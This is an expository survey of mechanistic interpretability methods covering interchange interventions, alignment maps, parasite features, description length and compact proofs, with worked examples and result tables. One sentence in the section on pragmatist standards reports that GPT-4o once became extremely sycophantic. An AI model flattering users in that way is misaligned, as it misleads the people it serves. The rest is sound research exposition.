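Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same models, inputs and variables. Barez and colleagues still listed it among the main benchmarks in November 2026. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition on it. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

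| Variable | Whole activation | Autoencoder features | Single neurons | Distributed alignment search | Best non-linear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Carry in addition | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

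Every method except intervening on the whole activation used the proposed algorithm to choose or learn its features. Distributed alignment search did best among the original methods, as expected, because only it could build new directions to fit the algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units.

The scores for cities look less impressive, especially for countries, given that doing nothing would score 50%. The clearest failure is the carry, for which scores in a second model, Gemma 2 2B, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable. The models may add in some other way, or store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

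The last column comes from a team that added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. These steps helped most with the cities and did not help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible, like a large probe, could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. They call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as findings about the model.

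## When an intervention succeeds but the claim is false

Adding non-linear steps to distributed alignment search loosens the alignment map, the invertible change of coordinates that an investigator applies to activations before swapping part of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every network counts as implementing every algorithm that solves its task. This result extends Putnam's claim about objects with the right inputs and outputs to neural networks, and it holds even though the network has to pass every interchange intervention.

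### A change of coordinates that contains the answers

The theorem assumes the following:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation of that layer leads to that output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
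- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two identical activations. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though in practice these models seem able to produce every token.

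A model that adds two-digit numbers shows why the theorem holds. Suppose someone claims that one coordinate of a layer stores the carry. We number all the possible addition problems, so that 17 + 25 is number 1 and 30 + 47 is number 2. We then choose an alignment map that turns the activation for problem *n* into a list of coordinates all equal to *n*. With two coordinates, 17 + 25 becomes (1, 1) and 30 + 47 becomes (2, 2). The first coordinate identifies the problem, so it also determines the carry.

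Swapping the first coordinate from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives (2, 1). No sum produces that pair, so the map doesn't assign it an activation, and we are free to choose one. Under the algorithm, 17 + 25 with a carry of 0 gives 32, so we pick an activation from which the later layers output 32, perhaps one very close to the activation for 15 + 17. For the opposite swap, (1, 2), we pick one that leads to 87. We never run out of activations, because the pairs can be listed, while the activations that lead to 32 fill a continuous region.

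Every swap now gives the predicted answer, whether or not the network computes a carry. The alignment map amounts to a table of the algorithm's answers for every pair of sums, and we had to run the algorithm to fill it in. By Aaronson's criterion, the computation is in the map. The network only represents different sums differently and outputs the number the map specifies.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample of inputs. A map that fits the sample perfectly might fail on every other input. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

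### Perfect scores for networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment with the equality network. With rotations, they also found a much worse fit in the third layer than in the first. When they used a small reversible neural network as the alignment map instead, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers. So the evidence that the two equalities are gone by the third layer depends on the restriction to rotations. In a second task, which combined three equalities with "and" and "or", rotations favoured one of two candidate algorithms in the later layers, but the reversible network matched both almost perfectly.

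The flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on equality networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Guessing would be right about half the time. As training went on, simpler maps gradually became as accurate as the flexible one.

Interventions failed for one algorithm, whose only stored variable is the first item. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured how well the flexible map fitted its own training examples. Its accuracy never rose above 55% with 1.28 million examples, but it exceeded 99% with 1,000. The map was apparently big enough to memorise the smaller set but not the larger one. Inputs that agree on both equalities also have very similar activations, which makes it hard for the map to tell their first items apart. The map's limited size kept the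 investigators from a false conclusion that a bigger map might have led them to.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on finishing a short story. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and the last words are "Kristi gave it to", so the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. In the test, they swapped half of the new coordinates at the middle layer.

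Only the two largest models learned the task, but models of all four sizes reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with random weights. The largest model began to get the stories right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map scored nearly 100% at every stage of the model's training. The accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own, though it was sometimes higher, and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

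The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these results, which are a more serious problem than the one it predicts. If a network can't finish the stories by itself but finishes them correctly under intervention, the ability must have come from the alignment map, which investigators trained on the algorithm's answers.

The test stories were new, but the names in them had all appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well. The random model's map had probably learned how to produce particular names, which doesn't help with names absent from training. Changing the test names separated a model that does the task from one that doesn't, without limiting the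 map.

A failed search isn't conclusive either. In one of five other training runs, the same model learned the task, but the search found no map that aligned it with the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An investigator can find too many explanations even without changing coordinates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which should be 1 when exactly one input is 1.

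They explained this network in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute the function when the rest is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly, then labelled the units in each with logical operations such as "both" or "at least one".

The same activations can fit more than one label. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. We can label the unit "at least one" by setting a threshold between 0 and 1, or "both" by setting it between 1 and 2. Méloux and colleagues kept every set of labels in which each unit's value followed from the values of the units before it. They found an average of 536 such sets per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

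The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for groups of units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Many algorithms compute this function. One computes "at least one" and "both" and checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "only the first" and "only the second" and checks whether either is true. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidates and found 159 ways to place them in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each candidate.

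When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the other method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

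These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Their circuit test also deletes the rest of the network, so it shows what a part can do alone, but the whole network might not rely on that part. And two on-off inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, apart from small amounts of noise, so each explanation is tested on few cases. A language model allows far more pairs, and some of the rival explanations would fail on them.

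The 159 perfect placements are harder to dismiss, because they passed the test that researchers use on large models. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest, and they discuss whether this matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which involve different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Perhaps an explanation of a network likewise only has to predict its behaviour and help people control it. That standard is reasonable for many purposes, but someone who claims that a network uses one algorithm rather than another needs an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different outputs, not just a perfect score for one of them.

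### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can arise with even less freedom, when researchers choose only a single direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain it in *Parasite Features* (2026) using two perpendicular directions. Activation along the disconnected direction differs between two kinds of input but has no effect on the output. Activation along the dormant direction would change the output if it varied, but it is the same for all the inputs.

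Let the first coordinate be the disconnected direction and the second the dormant one. The base input has activation (−1, 0) and the source input has (1, 0). The output changes only if the second coordinate moves well away from 0.

| What the investigator swaps | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected direction | (1, 0) | same |
| Dormant direction | (−1, 0) | same |
| Diagonal between them | (0, 1) | changes |

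For the last row, let *v* be the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The source's component along *v* is 0.71 and the base's is −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41*v*, or (1, 1), to the base. This transfers part of the difference between the inputs from the disconnected direction to the dormant one. Swapping in the other direction gives (0, −1), so the output appears to follow the source every time. A search that rewards successful swaps will find this diagonal, although the network never uses the difference between the inputs.

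In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that a direction isn't suspect just because later layers ignore part of it, since a network's real variables may also lie partly along ignored directions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) For example, in the network that stores grammatical number twice, in *a* and *b*, later layers read only *a*, but the activations vary along the diagonal, from (−1, −1) for singular to (1, 1) for plural. Swapping the value along the diagonal turns one activation exactly into the other, so the result isn't an illusion.

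Wu and colleagues are right about that, but an investigator can still tell the two cases apart by experiment. Swapping *a* alone has the full effect in the network with two copies, while neither part has any effect alone in Makelov and colleagues' example.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also point out that such an explanation still lets people predict and control what the network does. They think this settles the debate once everyone has said what the explanation is for. It does for someone who only wants to change the output, but the explanation would still mislead someone who wants to know what the network normally relies on, because the network doesn't normally rely on the diagonal.

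The activation (0, 1) is also suspicious because no input produces it. The swapped value is normal, since the source's activation measures 0.71 along *v*, but its combination with the rest of the base's activation is new. In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues called such activations divergent. *Parasite Features* reports their distinction between harmless divergence, which affects only directions that have no effect on later layers, and pernicious divergence, which sets off behaviour that the network doesn't normally show. An investigator therefore can't reject every intervention that pushes activations outside the normal range, but an effect that appears only outside that range needs further explanation before it counts as evidence.

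### Gender that controls the number of the verb

Dormant directions are a special case, but *Parasite Features* shows that a similar mistake can happen when the network uses the steering direction all the time.

In one thought experiment, we take a language model that matches verbs to their subjects correctly and add one unit to a layer. The unit is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model's output doesn't change. Some direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the alignment map picks the diagonal between the new unit and that direction, then copying the value along the diagonal from "the woman next to the counter" into "the man next to the counter" makes the model continue with "are". The interventions make it look as if the model uses plural verbs after feminine subjects.

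Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Such a feature can arise in a real model without an added unit, because networks keep information that a given task doesn't need, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense.

With a rotation, the investigator reads and writes along the same direction, and this limits the damage. If the distinguishing and steering directions are at right angles, and the inputs differ only along the first, the swap can move an activation along the second by at most half of that difference. A general invertible linear map has no such limit. Swapping one of its coordinates gives

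*h*_new = *h*_base + (*r* · (*h*_source − *h*_base)) *w*,

where *r* is the direction the map reads and *w* is the direction it writes. The only constraint on the two is that *r* · *w* = 1. We can let *r* be the gender unit and let *w* be the gender unit plus 5 times the steering direction. A masculine and a feminine subject differ by 2 along *r*, so the swap moves the activation by 10 along the steering direction.

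For this to work, the paper's theorem requires one direction that separates the two kinds of input and another that controls the output. The two kinds also have to be far apart compared with the variation within each kind. A single multiplier can then push every swap between kinds across the boundary between the two outputs, without pushing any swap within a kind across it. These conditions don't require the network to connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires a wider separation because rotations can't amplify.

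They tested the thought experiment on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. Their alignment map rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. After training on 400 sentence pairs, the alignment map made the subject's gender control the verb's number in new sentences too, and did so better than a rotation.

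The score measures, on a log scale, how much the swap raises the likelihood of the intended verb form relative to the other one. A score of 2.5 means that this relative likelihood rose about 12-fold. In a second model, Qwen2-1.5b, the new map scored 2.83 at its best layer and rotations scored 2.03. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did as well as the new map (2.53 against 2.46). Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations had found parasites there. If so, restricting the map to rotations wouldn't have prevented the problem even in a small model.

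### The carry in Llama's addition

That parasite is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of English verbs, but a parasite for a plausible variable could mislead researchers. Mueller and colleagues had used rotations to look for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B and not found a convincing one, although the model almost always gets two-digit sums right. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues seemed to find it at layer 20. Swapping the supposed carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked reliably on sums that weren't in the training data.

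In addition, a carry changes the answer by 10. They then used the same method to train new maps that would make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, which can't be part of addition. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. The method would therefore also have supported an algorithm in which carrying adds 3, so its success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama carries.

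Sutter and colleagues plotted the two special coordinates and covered the plane with a grid of points. For each point, they took a random sum from the test set, moved its activation there and recorded how much the answer changed. They also marked where the sums lie without an intervention.

If the coordinates held a real carry, sums with and without a carry would lie in different regions of the plot, and moving a sum from one region to the other would change its answer by 10. In Llama, the two groups lay apart along one diagonal, but both were in a region where the answer stayed the same. Only moving along the other diagonal, the steering direction, changed the answer by 10. In the same plot for a feature believed to be real, whether the subject is singular or plural in Pythia-1b, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb.

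The last check was to delete both coordinates.

| Llama 3.1 8B at layer 20 | Correct two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 99.1% |
| The two coordinates found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random directions (average of 10 trials) | 99.12% |

Deleting these coordinates caused Llama to make only about three more mistakes per thousand sums. If it needed them to carry, it should have made many more. The increase is slightly larger than the one random deletions caused, so the coordinates may play some role, but they clearly aren't essential. Sutter and colleagues add that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so this result alone doesn't prove that the coordinates are unused. The plot and the absurd carries also suggest that they are unused, and neither depends on deletion.

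Llama may still have a carry variable, since it could store one non-linearly. No one knows how common parasites are among published findings, though the paper constructed several without much trouble. The definition is also imprecise, because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent" and Sutter and colleagues have no exact criterion for that. They consider either of two signs sufficient: the concepts are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English, or moving along one direction doesn't affect where the other switches the output. A pair of directions that shows neither sign could still be a parasite.

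### Matching the check to the failure

| Failure | What it looks like in the data | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment map supplies the algorithm | High accuracy in every layer, in untrained networks, or above the network's own accuracy | Repeat the search on an untrained network, and test with new names or items |
| Several explanations fit | Rival algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places, also score 100% | Add inputs on which the rivals predict different outputs |
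| A disconnected direction drives a dormant one | The swap works, but neither part works alone, and the new activations are unlike any natural ones | Swap the parts separately, and compare the results with ordinary activations |
| A parasite feature | Both kinds of input lie where the output doesn't change | Plot the output over the plane, try to attach the feature to an absurd output, and delete the feature |

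An investigator needs more than one of these checks, because some failures pass the checks designed for others. Testing on new items exposed the alignment with the random language model, but it doesn't expose parasites. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences about subjects such as films and meals as positive or negative. The map made the answer depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, regardless of the adjectives. With nouns and adjectives that were all absent from its training data, the map still made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

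Comparing the new activations with natural ones can miss a parasite as well. Activity along a dormant direction stands out because ordinary inputs don't activate it. But a model uses its verb-number direction constantly, so a swap that misuses this direction in a sentence about one man may produce an activation that is wrong for that sentence but much like those of ordinary plural sentences.

The absurd-output check repeats the search on the same inputs and layer, changing only the target answers. It doesn't depend on spotting anything unusual in the activations, and it takes little compute. In the addition experiment, training a map for one layer of Llama took 95 minutes on a single graphics processor.

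## Limits on the mapping: simplicity, cost and generalisation

Most of the tests so far depend on which mappings investigators decide in advance to allow. If they allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that the network stores in another form, but if they allow every invertible map, they can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

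### Which maps to admit

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, because the next layer can read a linearly stored value in one step. Neuroscientists also often use linear maps to compare brain recordings with computational models. Geiger and colleagues report that some critics of this practice think arbitrary linear maps allow too much, while others think they may allow too little.

Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. This requires a common unit for complexity and error, which description length (discussed below) provides.

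Philosophers have proposed two restrictions. Godfrey-Smith would require the physical states behind one label to resemble each other, and Shagrir and Sprevak would require the states to have content already. Geiger and colleagues point out that neither restriction follows from the view that explaining a system means knowing how to manipulate it. A strange mapping can still give an investigator perfect control over the network, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs a different reason.

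Pragmatists judge a map by its uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as models that should help people predict, manipulate and control a network. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urges researchers to seek methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, but admits that he can't yet point to a success in AI safety. For example, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits contributed to the fix.

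Control alone is too weak a standard. Investigators could reliably control Llama's sums through the false carry feature, although the model hardly needed that feature. Prediction is a more demanding standard, and it is central to the position of Geiger and colleagues, who accept any map as showing implementation and then ask separately whether the result explains anything.

### A circuit that needs an odd translation

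Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the two-pair equality task, whose natural algorithm checks whether *B*₁ ("the first pair is equal") matches *B*₂ ("the second pair is equal"). In the circuit they describe, unit *D*₁ is 1 when the first pair is equal, but no other part of the circuit uses its value. Instead, unit *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies *D*₂.

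No unit stores whether the second pair is equal, but an investigator can still recover *B*₂ by checking whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ have the same value.

| First pair | Second pair | *D*₁ | *D*₂ (the answer) | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 1 | 1 | yes |
| equal | unequal | 1 | 0 | no |
| unequal | equal | 0 | 0 | yes |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 1 | no |

The last column always matches *B*₂. If the investigator changes *B*₁ to "true" in the third row and leaves *B*₂ alone, *D*₁ becomes 1, and *D*₂ must also become 1 to keep the two equal. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, but only because the translation writes the new answer into *D*₂, since changing *D*₁ alone has no effect.

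Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm. They think people who feel otherwise are really objecting to the explanation. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training.

Their example is a child who can do the task with shapes and faces and then sees arrows instead of faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results, they should be able to do the new task as long as they can tell whether two arrows match. We have no reason to expect this of the circuit, because *D*₂ doesn't use a separate judgement about the second pair.

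This position is consistent, but it makes the word "implements" mean very little. We learn almost nothing from a paper that reports an implementation under an unrestricted map unless it also shows that the algorithm predicts something new.

### How well the linear rule holds up

Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks, but this evidence is one-sided because linear methods can find only linear variables. Sutter and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence. As their language models learned to finish stories, the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler, which suggests that training had made the relevant information more accessible.

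*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest counterexample. Recurrent networks read a sequence of up to nine symbols, one at a time, and then had to repeat it. The symbols were drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks stored each symbol's position as a magnitude.

Decimal notation works similarly. We can store the digits 5, 2 and 7 as the number 5.27. To change the 2 to an 8, we add 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6 and get 5.87. All three digits lie along the same line, so no direction isolates the middle one. The networks do the same with a vector for each symbol. Their gates close gradually over the sequence, so later symbols enter at a different scale. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation because the symbols lie in layers of different sizes.

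They tried to replace chosen symbols in the stored sequence using three kinds of map. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly.

| Map | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Onion | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

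All these networks could do the task, so anyone who allowed only linear maps would have failed to find how the smallest one stored the symbols. The search method found linear subspaces in an equally small network that didn't receive its own earlier outputs, so the method didn't cause this failure. The onion map is not linear but is also simple, since it needs one vector per symbol and a rule for how the scale changes with position. In the largest networks both kinds of map work, so the success of one doesn't rule out the other.

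Large language models provide a milder exception. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but moving forward two days is always a turn through the same angle. Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days to a date.

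Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, "location" splits into two features. The two coordinates of the weekday circle aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The circle still lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate it if the investigator keeps two coordinates. The circle is therefore evidence against the idea that every concept has a single direction, but not against linear maps.

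A map can also be correct for a concept's individual values but wrong for the values between them. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning a later time of day moved the activation towards the next day, and concluded that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's later activity changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between.

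Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them by similar amounts. Steering along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering equally far along a time-of-day component outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. A readout map that labels the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as midnight therefore gives it a meaning that the model doesn't appear to use.

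### Applying, describing and finding a map

A "simple" map may be one that takes little computation to apply, little information to describe or little work to find. These requirements can differ greatly for the same map.

| Map | Applying it | Describing it | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one direction | cheap | cheap | usually cheap with labelled examples |
| Table with an answer for every input | cheap | expensive | expensive, since someone must work out every answer |
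| "Run this short chess program" | expensive | cheap | cheap for anyone who has the program |
| Decryption with a 1,000-bit key | cheap | cheap | perhaps impossible without the key |

Aaronson requires a reduction to be weaker than the problem. This limits only the computation needed to apply a map, so it rules out the chess program but not the table. To rule out the table, an investigator also has to take into account the length of the map's description.

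The principle of minimum description length combines that length with accuracy. It recommends the map with the smallest total of

*L*(map) + *L*(errors),

where *L*(map) is the number of bits needed to describe the map and *L*(errors) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Voita and Titov applied this idea to probes, and it can also compare a linear map with a more flexible one.

Suppose a concept applies to half of 1,000 inputs. Listing its values without a map takes 1,000 bits. A linear readout with 20 weights of 8 bits each takes 160 bits to describe. If the readout gets 20 inputs wrong, stating the number of errors takes about 10 more bits and identifying them takes 138, for a total of 308 bits. A flexible readout with 5,000 such weights takes 40,000 bits, even if it makes no mistakes.

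With a million inputs and the same error rates, the linear readout's total rises to about 141,600 bits, while the flexible readout's stays at 40,000. The flexible readout becomes the better choice at around 280,000 inputs. One answer to Sutter and colleagues' dilemma is therefore to make a map more complicated only when each extra bit of description saves more than one bit of corrections.

The measured simplicity of a mapping depends on how the investigator encodes it. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the description length of the flexible readout, and a label like "plural" is short only for someone who already has the concept. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into a structural cost, which depends only on the model, and a subjective cost of aligning the structure with human concepts. Investigators can limit the subjective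 part by choosing the coding scheme before they see the results.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Here "simpler" refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs. The theorem follows almost directly from this definition, because an explanation that reproduced every output would itself be such a program. It does not rule out short explanations, since the shortest program might be far shorter than the list of the network's weights. An account of one task can also be both short and exact, because it has to match the network only on that task.

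### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how well people understand a network by how short a proof of its accuracy they can give. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

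Shorter proofs use the method Gross and colleagues found in the networks. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to into its output. Gross and colleagues also proved that a network of this type handles an input correctly if it handles all the related simple inputs correctly. These simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

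Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the value that would hurt accuracy most.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to score explanations on accuracy and simplicity together,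 however they were found.

Arbitrary labels don't help with such a proof. A table of the algorithm's answers gives no information about the network until someone checks it against the network's outputs, and checking every entry takes as long as running the network on every input.

The method has also exposed a weakness in intervention experiments. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn operations similar to addition. Earlier researchers had used causal interventions to support one explanation of such networks. The same interventions also supported that explanation for a network where it couldn't be true. Failed attempts at a proof, by contrast, showed that some networks were not fully understood. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one counts only slightly against it, because the proof may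 have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets a target for these proofs, which is to reason from the weights alone in about as many operations as there are weights and inputs combined. For a block of 65,536 weights and 10,000 inputs, that is about 75,000 operations, whereas checking the block on every input takes about 655 million.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. If 100 terms can each change a result by 0.01, a proof must allow for a total error of 1. If their signs are random, the actual total is typically about 0.1, but the proof can't use that smaller figure without an explanation of why the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, this problem made their guarantee worthless, although the true error was small.

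Until recently, researchers also had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general recipe based on crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that describe several layers with one set of features. The recipe gives a meaningful guarantee for single layers of a small language model, but not yet for the whole model. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron. When only the largest feature at each neuron was kept, a crosscoder trained to avoid this preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Compact proofs are a demanding test that is so far practical only for small networks.

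### Why finding the right circuit can be hard

In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding a small circuit is hard. Given a network, an input and a size limit, it is NP-hard to decide whether some circuit within the limit gives the same output as the whole network on that input. No polynomial-time method can therefore always succeed unless P equals NP.

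Adolfi and colleagues' proof turns the problem of finding large cliques, which is NP-hard, into a question about circuits. A clique is a group of people who all know each other. They build a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. This network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when there is a clique of *k* people. For a clique of four, the circuit has 12 neurons, six for the pairs, four for the people and the two extra ones. Four people form six such pairs only if they all know each other. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

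*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many other questions about circuits. Many of these questions remain hard for shallow networks, and many can't be approximated efficiently. Some of these results rest on another unproved conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1].

These are worst-case results about networks built to encode puzzles, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues defend starting with the worst case because nobody yet knows which assumptions about real networks would help.

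They also found easier problems that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one necessary neuron, even if other neurons are superfluous. Repeated halving finds one. For example, if 1,024 neurons are listed in any order, the whole list works and an empty list doesn't, so the search starts by testing the first 512. If they work, it tests the first 256, and if not, the first 768. After ten tests, this leaves a list that works but stops working when its last neuron is removed.

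A map that is hard to find may still be genuine. Once someone proposes the twelve-neuron circuit, a single run shows whether it gives the right output on that input. The encrypted robot's key was also hard to find but easy to use. The harder the search, the less we can conclude from its failure. Once we have found a map, we should ask how much computation and information it contains, rather than how hard it was to find.

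### Predicting new cases

A short map can still fit the examples by accident, so the investigator needs to settle on the map using some inputs and then use it to make predictions about others. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that we are justified in calling something a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in how a system generalises.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a known mechanism helps predict when a model will make mistakes. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including judging whether a price lies within a given range. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier work and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the model, using familiar inputs. They then changed details that shouldn't matter,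 such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and predicted which of the model's answers would be right.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from the new input and inserts it into several familiar inputs that the model handles correctly. If the model's answer is that a price in lira is within the range, the inserted value should produce the same answer for the familiar prices. The more often the answers agree, the more likely the model is to have processed the new input in its usual way.

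Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the last word of the prompt. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows five of their ten tests. For confidence, it gives the best of four measures on each test.

| Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
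|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
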